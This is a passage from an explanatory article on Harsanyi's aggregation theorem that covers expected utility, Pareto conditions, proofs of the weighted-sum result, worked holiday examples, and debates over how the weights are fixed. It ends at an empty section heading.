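# Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem for Sets of Candidate Value Functions

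## What is a set of candidate utility functions, and when does it agree?

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, a result in welfare economics and decision theory, describes how one decision-maker can combine several rankings of the same options. John Harsanyi proved it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Roughly, if the decision-maker and everyone it acts for rank risky options by expected utility, and the decision-maker never goes against a preference they all share, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of their utility functions. Harsanyi had in mind a person judging what is good for society, but the same mathematics applies to a guardian who is unsure what a patient would have wanted, or a machine with more than one goal.

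### Lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a final result, described in as much detail as matters to anyone concerned. People rarely get to choose outcomes directly. Suppose you think rain and sunshine are equally likely, and you leave your umbrella at home. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) put it in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, you have then chosen an even chance of getting wet or staying dry. If you take the umbrella, you are certain to stay dry. Decision theorists use the word "lottery" for an option that yields outcomes with stated probabilities. A certain outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1.

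Economists speak of "risk" when the probabilities come with the option, as in roulette, and of "uncertainty" when people have to supply their own, as in betting on a horse race. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, stress that Harsanyi worked with risk. Everyone in his setting uses the same probabilities, and disagreement about the facts is a separate and harder problem.

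A utility function attaches a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. For a lottery p that yields outcomes x1 to xk with probabilities p1 to pk,

U(p) = p1·U(x1) + … + pk·U(xk).

An agent maximises expected utility if it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

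In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit this formula if they satisfy a few conditions, or axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a version with four axioms. A person who likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least can serve as an example for all four.

Completeness means that the person finds one of any two lotteries at least as good as the other. Given a strawberry and a coin toss between a banana and a coconut, they must prefer one or be indifferent. Transitivity means that if lottery L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. Someone who prefers bananas to strawberries and strawberries to coconuts therefore also prefers bananas to coconuts. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never changes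 which of them is better. For this person, a 30% chance of a banana is therefore better than a 30% chance of a strawberry if both lotteries otherwise give a coconut. Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. Some gamble between a banana and a coconut, where the banana isn't certain, is better than a sure strawberry, and some other gamble between them, where the banana is still possible, is worse.

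Philosophers dispute some of these requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness, because rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but does not oblige them to make any. Most decision theorists accept a milder condition, that it should be possible to fill the gaps in a person's judgements without violating the other requirements. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that critics have also questioned whether the axioms are fair demands on a ranking of what is better overall, even if they are fair demands on one person's choices.

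### Why utility has no natural zero or unit

The proof that the axioms imply a utility function constructs one from the person's preferences between lotteries. We assign the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut a utility of 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability s at which the person is indifferent between a sure strawberry and a lottery that gives a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. Suppose s is 0.6, and the same test gives an apple a utility of 0.2.

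Suppose we offer the person a coin toss between the strawberry and the apple. The axioms allow them to swap each fruit for the gamble they rate equal to it. After the swap, the toss leads to a banana with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 and to a coconut otherwise, so its utility on this scale is 0.4, the average of the two fruits' utilities. In this sense, expected utility results from repeated substitution and the ordinary rules for adding and multiplying probabilities.

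The choice of 0 and 1 as the endpoints is arbitrary. If we give the coconut 10 and the banana 30 instead, the strawberry gets 10 + 20 × 0.6 = 22 and the apple gets 14, and every preference between lotteries stays the same. In general, if u is a utility function for someone's preferences, so is a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. Ratios of differences in utility are the same on every such scale. The strawberry's lead over the apple is twice the apple's lead over the coconut on both scales here (0.4 against 0.2, or 8 against 4). Ratios of the utilities themselves are meaningless because they change with the scale. The strawberry has three times the apple's utility on the first scale and about 1.6 times on the second.

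This matters once there are two people. If Ann and Bob each rate something at 0.6 on scales built separately, they may not benefit from it equally. In a footnote, Harsanyi makes the stronger point that even two people with identical preferences over all lotteries could have different levels of utility, because preferences don't determine the zero point or the scale.

### What the candidates can stand for

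A set of candidate utility functions is a list u1, u2, …, un, all defined on the same lotteries, which one agent has to take into account. In most of the literature, each candidate is one person's utility function, and the agent is what economists call the social planner or observer. Mongin and Pivato remark that this planner may be an individual or an institution. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* puts an AI in the planner's place. It applies the theorem to the utility function an AI would need under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to derive an AI's goals from what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

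The candidates can also be rival hypotheses about a single person. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may suspect that the patient cared most about either living long or living without pain. Each hypothesis gives a different utility function over treatments, and at most one is right. Harsanyi came close to this reading when he answered the objection that consumers are often irrational. He suggested replacing people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would show with perfect information and perfect care. Nobody observes true preferences directly, so an agent following his suggestion would usually have to consider several guesses about them.

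The candidates can also be objectives of one system, such as speed and safety for a program that routes ambulances. Mongin and Pivato mention in a note that the "individuals" in the theorem can be successive generations.

The mathematics is the same in all these cases. It requires each candidate to be an expected-utility function on a common set of lotteries, but it does not depend on what the candidate describes. Some recent work drops the social vocabulary. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), for example, calls the aggregate function the decision-maker's utility rather than the group's. Greaves interprets the individual rankings as what is better for each person, while Harsanyi and most commentators interpret them as what each person prefers, but the formal argument is the same.

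The meaning of a weight depends on what the candidates are. If they are people, a weight mixes how much a person's interests count with a conversion rate between that person's scale and the others. If they are hypotheses, the natural reading is that it mixes the probability of the hypothesis with a similar conversion rate. For an engineer's objectives it is an exchange rate that somebody has chosen, and for generations it works as a discount factor. A letter in which the patient describes their wishes should therefore change the weights on two hypotheses about that patient, but it is much less clear what evidence should change the weights on two different patients.

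Harsanyi himself drew an analogy between the two cases. In a passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote from his 1955 paper, he observes that a rational person must act as if they had assigned probabilities to all the hypotheses in play, even with too little information to do so objectively. He argues that a rational and impartial person must likewise act as if they had compared different people's utilities. The analogy does not imply that a person's weight is a probability.

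### When the candidates agree

Candidates often conflict, but when they agree, three rules named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto connect their scores to the agent's ranking. Under Pareto indifference, the agent is indifferent between two options that score the same as each other on every candidate. Under weak Pareto, the agent strictly prefers one option to another if the first scores higher on every candidate. One option Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every candidate and higher on at least one. Strong Pareto combines Pareto indifference with a strict preference for any option over those it Pareto-dominates.

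The table applies the rules to four pairs of options, with the score on the first candidate written before the score on the second.

| First option | Second option | Pareto indifference | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | indifferent | no constraint | indifferent |
| (0.6, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | no constraint | no constraint | prefer first |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | no constraint | prefer first | prefer first |
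| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | no constraint | no constraint | no constraint |

Strong Pareto implies the other two rules. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, divides strong Pareto slightly differently. His first half requires the agent to rank an option at least as high as another whenever it scores at least as high on every candidate, and his second half adds the strict preference. The first half implies Pareto indifference, because when two options score equally on every candidate, the agent must rank each at least as high as the other. Weak Pareto does not imply Pareto indifference. An agent could prefer an option whenever every candidate scores it higher, and still prefer one of two options that every candidate scores equally.

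All of this applies to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes, which is a substantive assumption. In a variant of an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and neither wants a coconut. In one coin toss, heads gives both the fruit they want and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both tosses give each person an even chance of their preferred fruit, so Ann and Bob are indifferent between them, and Pareto indifference requires the agent to be indifferent too. Yet the second toss is certain to leave one of them worse off than the other. Greaves accepts that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject Pareto rules for lotteries. This objection is strongest when the candidates are people, because two hypotheses about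 one patient involve no second person who could be worse off.

### Two candidates and three options

Suppose there are two candidate utility functions, u1 and u2, each scaled from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. Option A is worth (1, 0), meaning 1 on u1 and 0 on u2, option B is worth (0.6, 0.6), and option C is worth (0, 1). For example, u1 and u2 could represent the preferences of two people planning a holiday together, where A is the first person's favourite destination, C is the second person's, and B is a place both like fairly well. The value of 0.6 means that the first person is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, and the second person is indifferent between B and the same lottery with the two chances swapped.

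None of the three sure options dominates another. A beats B on u1 (1 against 0.6) but loses on u2 (0 against 0.6). C beats B on u2 and loses on u1 by the same amounts. A beats C on u1 (1 against 0) but loses on u2 (0 against 1). An agent that compared only these sure options would find no pair that u1 and u2 rank the same way.

Lotteries change that. A fair coin toss between A and C has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on u1, and likewise 0.5 on u2. B, at (0.6, 0.6), is better on both candidates, so even weak Pareto is enough to make the agent prefer B to the toss. More generally, a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise is worth (p, 1 − p), so B dominates it for every p from 0.4 to 0.6. At either end of that range, B and the lottery tie on one candidate, so only strong Pareto applies. Outside the range, the lottery is better on one candidate and B is better on the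 other, so the candidates disagree.

So agreement about a gamble restricts how the agent may rank the sure options, even though the candidates disagree about every pair of them. If the agent maximises expected utility, its utility for B must exceed the average of its utilities for A and C. It therefore cannot rank B last, and if it rates A and C equally, it must rank B first. Changing the zero or the unit of either candidate's scale doesn't affect this argument, because dominance compares each candidate's scores only with that candidate's other scores.

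### The question Harsanyi answered in 1955

When Harsanyi wrote, economists had largely abandoned the idea of social welfare as a sum of individual utilities, because followers of Pareto objected to measuring utility and comparing it between people. Harsanyi's paper opens with the replacement Abram Bergson had recommended, the social welfare function, which can be any mathematical function of economic and other social variables that suits a person's own value judgements. Economists generally agreed that it should rise when individuals' utilities rise, but otherwise left its form open. Harsanyi asked whether reasonable conditions would narrow that form, and found that expected utility together with Pareto indifference leaves only weighted sums. He used no stronger Pareto rule in the proof, and remarked in a footnote that ruling out negative weights would take one more postulate. The social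 preferences in his theorem are always those of a particular person with views about social welfare, so two people who accept his conditions can still arrive at different weights.

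## Why must an expected-utility agent that respects unanimity maximise a weighted sum?

Harsanyi's 1955 argument used only Pareto indifference. Economists later found that the stronger Pareto rules affect only the signs of the weights.

### The theorem and its versions

Let u1, …, un be the candidates and U the agent's own utility function, all of them expected-utility functions on the same lotteries. If the agent obeys Pareto indifference, there are numbers w1, …, wn and b such that

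U = w1·u1 + … + wn·un + b.

The constant b does not affect the ranking. The weights can be positive, negative or zero. An agent whose preferences are the opposite of Ann's is still indifferent whenever she is, so it satisfies the rule with a weight of −1 on Ann.

In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato condenses a 1991 treatment by the economist John Weymark into one theorem with several parts. One part uses semistrong Pareto, which requires the agent to rank one option at least as high as another whenever the first scores at least as high on every candidate. The table adds weak Pareto, which Pivato's page leaves out.

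| Rule the agent obeys | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | zero or positive |
| Weak Pareto, if some lottery beats another on every candidate | zero or positive, at least one of them positive |
| Strong Pareto | can all be positive |

Conversely, an agent that maximises a sum with weights of the kind in the right-hand column obeys the rule on the left.

*A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) shows with two small examples that the extra condition on weak Pareto is necessary. In the first, two people have exactly opposite preferences. No lottery is better for both, so weak Pareto places no constraint on the agent, who can rank options by something neither person cares about. In the second, one person is indifferent between all options, and the agent's preferences are the reverse of the other person's. Weak Pareto again places no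 constraint, because no option is strictly better for the indifferent person. Pareto indifference also holds, yet the other person's weight has to be negative.

Such cases are rare. If no candidate equals a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, some lottery beats another on every candidate. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* similarly argues that even people who seem to oppose everyone else in a group usually share some preference with them.

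### Where the addition comes from

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the two-person case almost without algebra, using the coin tosses with fruit from the previous section. In one toss, Ann and Bob either both get the fruit they want or both get a coconut. In the other, exactly one of them gets the fruit they want. Pareto indifference makes the agent indifferent between the tosses, so they must have the same expected utility for the agent. If we set the agent's utility for two coconuts at 0, this means

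½·U(apple, strawberry) + ½·0 = ½·U(apple, coconut) + ½·U(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the agent's utility for satisfying both people is the sum of its utilities for satisfying each of them alone. If Bob gets a coconut in every outcome, the agent must rank the options as Ann does. So its utility for giving Ann some fruit is Ann's utility for that fruit multiplied by a fixed number. The same is true of Bob, and these two numbers are the weights.

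The argument assumes that some outcomes change one person's share and leave the other's alone. Harsanyi's proof made a similar assumption. For each person, it used a prospect that gives that person some utility and everyone else none, without showing that such prospects exist. They don't exist in every case. For example, if Cara's utility function is the sum of Ann's and Bob's, no option can raise Cara's utility while leaving Ann's and Bob's unchanged.

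Harsanyi's theorem is correct, but according to Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, his 1955 argument for it "lacked definiteness" and his 1977 restatement of that argument contains a mistake. Resnik published an alleged counterexample in 1983. Domotor (1979), Fishburn (1984), Border (1985) and Selinger (1986) published new proofs. Coulhon and Mongin regard Domotor's and Fishburn's as the most general, and they added a shorter one of their own.

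### A proof for finitely many outcomes

Suppose there are m possible outcomes. We can write a utility function u as a list of m numbers and a lottery as a list of m probabilities. For two lotteries p and q, the difference d = p − q is a list of m numbers that add up to zero. If we multiply each entry of d by the utility of the matching outcome and add up the results, we get u·d, which is the expected utility of p minus the expected utility of q. So p is better than q according to u exactly when u·d is positive.

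In the holiday example, A was worth (1, 0), B was worth (0.6, 0.6) and C was worth (0, 1). If we list the outcomes in the order A, B, C, the difference between B and a fair coin toss over A and C is d = (−0.5, 1, −0.5). The first candidate is u1 = (1, 0.6, 0), so u1·d = −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1. The result for u2 is also 0.1, so B has a higher expected value than the toss under both candidates.

Conversely, every list that adds up to zero is a positive multiple of a difference between two lotteries. Its positive entries and its negative entries have the same total size, so dividing the size of each entry by that total gives the probabilities for the two lotteries. A rule about all pairs of lotteries is therefore a rule about all zero-sum lists.

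**Pareto indifference** implies that U·d = 0 for every zero-sum d with u1·d = … = un·d = 0. So U is perpendicular to everything that is perpendicular to all the candidates and to the list (1, 1, …, 1). By a standard fact of linear algebra, U is therefore a linear combination of the candidates and that list, which gives U = w1·u1 + … + wn·un + b. Pareto indifference alone does not restrict the signs of the weights w1, …, wn.

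**Semistrong Pareto.** The signs of the weights come from Farkas's lemma. For any lists t and v1, …, vk, exactly one of these holds: either t equals a combination of v1, …, vk with non-negative coefficients, plus a constant, or some zero-sum list d has vi·d ≥ 0 for every i and t·d < 0. Geometrically, the non-negative combinations form a cone, and a flat plane can separate the cone from any point outside it. The list d is perpendicular to that plane.

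Let U be the target and let the candidates be the other lists. If a zero-sum d of the kind described existed, there would be two lotteries such that the first scores at least as high as the second on every candidate, but the agent strictly prefers the second. That preference would violate semistrong Pareto, so no such d exists, and U is a combination of the candidates with non-negative weights.

**Weak Pareto.** Suppose that some zero-sum e has ui·e > 0 for every candidate, which is the extra condition in the table. If the agent violates semistrong Pareto at some d, then adding a small enough positive multiple of e to d gives a list that is strictly positive on every candidate but still negative on U, which violates weak Pareto. An agent that obeys weak Pareto must therefore obey semistrong Pareto, so its weights are not negative. They can't all be zero, since the agent would then be indifferent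 between all lotteries, while weak Pareto requires a strict preference between the two behind e. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the same device, which it calls sweetening the pot, to get from weak Pareto to Pareto indifference.

**Strong Pareto.** Here we apply the lemma once for each candidate, starting with u1. Strong Pareto rules out any d that is positive on u1, not negative on the other candidates, and zero or negative on U. Let the target be −u1 and the other lists be u1, …, un and −U. Farkas's lemma gives numbers c, a1, …, an, none of them negative, with

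c·U = u1 + a1·u1 + … + an·un + constant.

If c is positive, dividing by it gives a formula for U in which u1 has a positive weight and no weight is negative. If c is zero, the weighted sum on the right is constant. Adding it to the formula we already have for U makes the weight on u1 positive without changing the agent's ranking. We repeat the argument for every other candidate and average the n formulas, which gives every candidate a positive weight.

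De Meyer and Mongin prove the same results without assuming finitely many outcomes. They need only the convexity of the set of possible score vectors, meaning that the set contains every mixture of any two of its members. They then use planes to separate convex sets. They credit Domotor with probably the first full attempt to settle the signs of the weights, Fishburn with the semistrong case, and Weymark with the weak and strong cases for finitely many outcomes.

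They also use the theorem to derive probabilities. Suppose someone chooses between acts, where an act yields one lottery if it rains and another if it doesn't. We can treat each state as a candidate that scores an act by the utility of the lottery the act yields in that state. Semistrong Pareto is then the usual requirement that one act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good in every state. So the theorem gives each state a non-negative weight, and these weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the person's subjective probabilities. Anscombe and Aumann published this result in 1963. It fits the reading of candidates as rival hypotheses, where a weight is partly a probability.

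### The weights in the holiday example

Let the agent's utilities for A, B and C be a, β and c. Solving three equations gives

w1 = 5β − 2a − 3c and w2 = 5β − 3a − 2c.

There is a solution for any a, β and c, so Pareto indifference alone rules out nothing here. For example, an agent that rates A and C at 1 and B at 0 has weights of −5 and −5. Both weights are non-negative exactly when β is at least 0.4a + 0.6c and at least 0.6a + 0.4c. These are the agent's expected utilities for the two lotteries between A and C that tie with B on one candidate and lose to it on the other. Requiring non-negative weights is therefore equivalent to requiring the agent to respect these two dominance comparisons.

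Once we fix the scales, the weights in this example are unique, but in other cases they may not be. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state that the weights are unique if and only if no candidate is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. For expected-utility functions, this is equivalent to Weymark's condition of independent prospects, which requires, for each candidate, a pair of lotteries that have different expected values under that candidate and the same expected value under each of the others. In a simplified version of one of Fleurbaey and Mongin's examples, u3 = u1 + u2 and the agent maximises u1 + u2 + u3, which also equals 3·u1 + 3·u2 − u3. This agent satisfies strong Pareto even though the second formula gives u3 a negative weight, so a negative weight alone doesn't show that an agent ignores or opposes a candidate.

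The theorem also doesn't connect the weights for one list of candidates with the weights for another. If Bob's tastes change, an agent could triple Ann's weight without breaking any of Harsanyi's conditions. Coulhon and Mongin close this gap by considering a rule that gives the agent a utility function for every possible list of candidates. They require that the agent's utility for an option depend only on the scores the option receives. Because the rule covers every possible list, any two score vectors a and b are the scores of two lotteries under some list, and a mixture of those lotteries has the same mixture of a and b as its score vector. Because the agent maximises expected utility, its utility for the mixture is the same mixture of its utilities for the two lotteries. The agent's utility must therefore be the same weighted sum of scores, plus a constant, for every list. The next section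 discusses which weights to use.

### What the sum measures

An expected-utility ranking can also be represented by functions other than expected utility. The cube of an expected utility, for example, puts all lotteries in the same order, but it is not a weighted sum of the candidates. Weymark therefore warned against attaching significance to the linear form. Amartya Sen also argued that the candidates' numbers come from choices between gambles, and that nothing in the theorem shows they measure how well off people are. In his view, Harsanyi had proved a result about how to represent preferences but had not shown that anyone should add up welfare.

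Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen's objection by imagining an observer who ranks sure outcomes by the sum of people's welfare, measured on scales that don't depend on gambles. Suppose this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference. Given some technical assumptions, each person's welfare scale must then be an expected-utility scale for that person, up to the choice of zero and unit. Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions therefore maximises a weighted sum of welfare. The argument depends on a traditional utilitarian accepting both conditions for lotteries, and it leaves the weights unequal. If the candidates are a machine's objectives, there may be no welfare to measure, in which case Sen's objection doesn't arise.

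### A different theorem, about single choices

Harsanyi's theorem is easy to confuse with a result about Pareto-optimal points of a convex set. Suppose an agent can randomise, so that the score vectors it can reach form a convex set. If it picks a point that no other reachable point Pareto-dominates, that point maximises some weighted sum of the candidates' scores, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

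No reachable score vector is higher than the chosen vector s on every candidate. The vectors that are higher form an upper region. This region and the reachable set are both convex and don't overlap, so a plane separates them, and the plane's coefficients are the weights. The weights can't be negative, because raising any one score of a vector in the upper region keeps it there. Some of them may have to be zero, though. For example, if the reachable set is the quarter of the unit disc where u1 and u2 are both nonnegative, nothing dominates the point (1, 0), but it maximises a weighted sum only when u2 has zero weight.

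*A fungibility theorem*, a forum post, applies this to people who have no single utility function. For example, someone may care about their family, the survival of civilisation and the welfare of all mammals, but trade these off inconsistently. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after each possible history of observations and actions. Randomising between two policies is itself a policy, so the achievable expected scores on these values form a convex set. Either some other policy would serve at least one of the person's values better and none worse, or their policy is Pareto-optimal and already maximises a weighted sum of the scores. The ratio of two weights is then a rate at which they should trade one value for another.

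Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, the convexity argument doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Its conclusion is weaker, because its weights explain only one choice from one set of options, while Harsanyi's theorem gives a single set of weights for the agent's entire ranking.

In the holiday example, let w be the weight on u1 and 1 − w the weight on u2. Then A is worth w, C is worth 1 − w and B is worth 0.6 for any w, so an agent that maximises the sum can choose B when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. If B were instead worth (0.4, 0.4), no weights would lead to B, because either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5. None of the three sure options would dominate another, but a fair toss between A and C would give both people 0.5, so B would not be Pareto-optimal and the theorem would not apply to it. If the agent could not randomise, B would be an undominated choice that maximises no weighted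 sum.

The weights can also vary from one set of options to the next. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the option with the largest product of the two people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose each would get 0 without one. Among the lotteries between A and C, the solution picks the fair toss, worth (0.5, 0.5). That toss maximises a weighted sum only if the weights are equal. Now suppose that C has closed and the best substitute, D, is worth (0, 0.5). Among the lotteries between A and D, the solution again picks a fair toss, now worth (0.5, 0.25), but this toss maximises a weighted sum only if the weight on u2 is twice the weight on u1, so no single weighted sum explains both choices. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that neither the Nash solution nor its best-known rival,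 the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, can come from a ranking that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

One commenter on *A fungibility theorem* took this as a reason to doubt that Pareto-optimal choice should lead anyone to maximise a weighted sum. Another replied that the two people should look at the whole policy. If they expect to face each set of options with equal probability, the Nash solution gives them (0.5, 0.375) on average. They could instead agree to take C when it is available and A when it isn't, for an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better for the second person and no worse for the first. A policy that is Pareto-optimal across both situations does maximise one weighted sum. The first commenter answered that the weights then depend on how likely the people thought each situation was. I think both are right, because a fixed set of expectations does give a fixed sum, but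 the convexity result doesn't determine those expectations.

### Agents that reject a premise

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that readers who dislike adding up utilities should learn to like it. A commenter objected that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can reject a premise. Two agents that care about equality illustrate what rejecting a premise means giving up.

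Suppose an agent's utility for each outcome is the lower of the two people's utilities, and it maximises the expected value of that number. It satisfies all the expected-utility axioms. If B is worth (0.4, 0.4), the agent's utility is 0.4 for B and 0 for both A and C, so its expected utility for a toss between A and C is also 0. It therefore prefers B, although both people prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. On these three options its utility function is −2·u1 − 2·u2 + 2, so both of the theorem's weights are negative. If B is worth (0.6, 0.6) instead, the same agent has weights of 3 and 3 and breaks no Pareto rule on these options. Its conflict with unanimity is easy to miss because it appears only with some sets of options. If a designer patched the agent with an instruction to follow any unanimous preference, it would no longer maximise expected utility, as the post's author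 points out in the comments.

Now suppose the agent ranks lotteries by the lower of the two people's expected utilities. It respects weak Pareto, because if both expected utilities rise, so does the lower one. But it violates independence. The agent prefers a lottery with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C, worth (0.1, 0.9), to A itself, because the lower expected utility is 0.1 for the lottery and 0 for A. If we replace half of each option with C, the lottery becomes worth (0.05, 0.95) and A becomes a fair toss worth (0.5, 0.5). The agent now prefers the toss, but independence requires its preference to stay the same when both options are mixed equally with C.

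### Diamond's coin toss

Some people think that violation is a good thing. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond published a comment on Harsanyi's paper with a case much like the choice between A and C, in which only one of two people can have what they want. Suppose the agent is indifferent about who gets it. By independence, it must also be indifferent between giving it to the first person outright and tossing a fair coin, because the toss only replaces a half chance of the first person getting it with an equally good half chance of the second person getting it. Diamond thought the toss was better, since it gives the second person a fair chance. The agent that ranks lotteries by the lower of the two people's expected utilities also ranks the toss higher, scoring it 0.5 and either sure outcome 0.

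A defender of independence can point out that if the coin favours the first person, the agent must then choose between carrying out A and tossing again. If it ranks a fresh toss above A, it will never finish. Diamond's supporters can answer that A after a toss is a different outcome from A without one, because the second person has already had a fair chance. This makes the preference consistent with expected utility, but the disagreement then moves to the Pareto rules. If neither person cares how the decision was made, the two versions of A score the same on both candidates, so an agent that prefers one violates Pareto indifference. If they do care, the value of fair treatment belongs in their own utility functions, and the theorem applies as before.

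A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gave a bargaining version. One party wants the universe turned into paperclips and the other wants it turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither party worse off than fighting would have to prefer a 50/50 lottery to either sure outcome, which no expected-utility agent can do. Another participant proposed tossing the coin first, then building an expected-utility agent for whichever goal wins. The commenter accepted that this works technically, but replied that the parties' joint preferences are then in the coin toss rather than the agent.

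Fleurbaey and Mongin consider Diamond's objection weighty. Like the earlier objection from equality, it is much weaker when the candidates are hypotheses about one patient.

### When the agent only nearly respects unanimity

According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, the conclusion still holds approximately if the agent breaks the Pareto rule slightly, as any real decision-maker will. Suppose that whenever an option x scores at least as high as y on every candidate, the agent's utility for x is at least its utility for y minus some small number ε. Then some weighted sum of the candidates, with no negative weights, differs from the agent's utility by at most ε/2 on every lottery. The converse also holds. A similar result holds for Pareto indifference, except that the weights can have any sign.

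The factor of one half comes from centring. After we subtract the best weighted sum, the highest and lowest values of the remainder differ by at most ε. If we then add a constant to centre the remainder on zero, its absolute value is at most ε/2. Under mild conditions, which always hold when there are finitely many outcomes, the distance to the nearest weighted sum plus a constant is exactly half the agent's worst violation.

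Suppose an agent in the original holiday example has utility 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. A lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C is worth (0.6, 0.4) to the two people, so B, at (0.6, 0.6), is at least as good for both. But the agent's expected utility is 0.6 for the lottery and 0.5 for B, and this gap of 0.1 is its worst violation of unanimity. The function u1 − 0.05 gives 0.95 for A, 0.55 for B and −0.05 for C, each exactly 0.05 away from the agent's utility, so the agent behaves almost as if only the first person counted. The weights that fit the agent exactly, from the formulas above, are 0.5 and −0.5, so a weighted sum that fits approximately can have quite different weights from one that fits exactly.

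ε is measured on the agent's own scale, so it means little until we compare it with the agent's utility difference between two reference options. If ε is as large as the agent's whole range of utilities, the condition is trivially satisfied. This happens with the agent that maximises the expected minimum when B is worth (0.4, 0.4). Its worst violation is 0.4, its utilities run from 0 to 0.4, and the nearest non-negative weighted sum is a constant. Strictly positive weights are also harder to guarantee than in the exact theorem, because the obvious approximate version of strong Pareto doesn't ensure them.

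The stability result also relaxes only the unanimity premise. It still requires the agent to maximise expected utility exactly, so it gives no bound for an agent that ranks lotteries by the lower of two expected utilities, even if that agent violates independence only slightly.

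## What fixes the weights?

Harsanyi's premises are compatible with any choice of positive weights. In the holiday example, where A is worth (1, 0), B is worth (0.6, 0.6) and C is worth (0, 1), an agent that maximises u1 + u2 ranks B first, while an agent that maximises 5·u1 + u2 ranks A first. Both agents maximise expected utility and satisfy strong Pareto. The theorem shows that anyone with such a ranking has weights, which an observer could work out from the ranking, but it doesn't help someone who has not yet decided how to rank the options.

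### Rescaling a candidate

An agent that maximises u1 + u2 gives A, B and C the scores 1, 1.2 and 1. Suppose the first person now reports utilities on a scale from 0 to 10, so that v1 = 10·u1 and the three destinations are worth 10, 6 and 0 to them. Their preferences haven't changed. The same agent now maximises 0.1·v1 + u2, which gives the same scores, so the first person's weight is a tenth of what it was but the agent's ranking is unchanged. If the agent had kept a weight of 1 on v1, the scores would be 10, 6.6 and 1, and A would come first instead of B.

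A designer can therefore follow the instruction "give everyone equal weight" only after someone has chosen a unit for each scale. Whatever units are chosen, the agent treats moving the first person from C to A as exactly as important as moving the second person from A to C. To set weights, the designer has to make this kind of judgement about how important a change for one person is compared with a change for another.

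*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that, without normalization, anyone can change the outcome of a sum of utilities by rescaling the utility function they declare.

### When many sets of weights fit

Even with the scales fixed, the agent's ranking may not determine its weights. Suppose Cara joins the holiday. She likes B best and is indifferent between A and C, so u3 is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. For every destination, u1 + u2 = 1 + 0.2·u3. Maximising u1 + u2 + u3 therefore ranks all lotteries over the three destinations the same way as maximising 6·u1 + 6·u2 or u3 alone. An observer could say that the agent counts all three people equally, that it ignores Cara, or that it cares only about Cara, and no choice among these lotteries would show which description was right. Adding a fourth destination that only Cara likes would make it possible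 to tell them apart.

Here u3 = 5·u1 + 5·u2 − 5, so the candidates are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. With m outcomes, at most m − 1 candidates can be independent in this sense, because each candidate is a list of m numbers and the constant list takes up one of the m dimensions. With three people choosing among three destinations, the weights are therefore never unique.

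The condition of independent prospects therefore fails for this group. It requires every person to have a pair of lotteries "for which that individual alone is not indifferent" (d'Aspremont and Mongin, *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*). Before Cara joined, the first traveller had such a pair: B, and a lottery with a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A. The second traveller rates both at 0.6, while the first rates them at 0.6 and 0.4. Cara has no such pair, because she is indifferent between two lotteries whenever both of the others are.

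Fleurbaey and Mongin note that private goods usually satisfy a condition of this kind, because throwing away one person's dinner changes only that person's utility. Shared goods, such as a joint holiday, satisfy it only if people's preferences differ enough. If two travellers have identical preferences and scales, only the sum of their weights affects the agent's ranking.

### Is it a sum of welfare?

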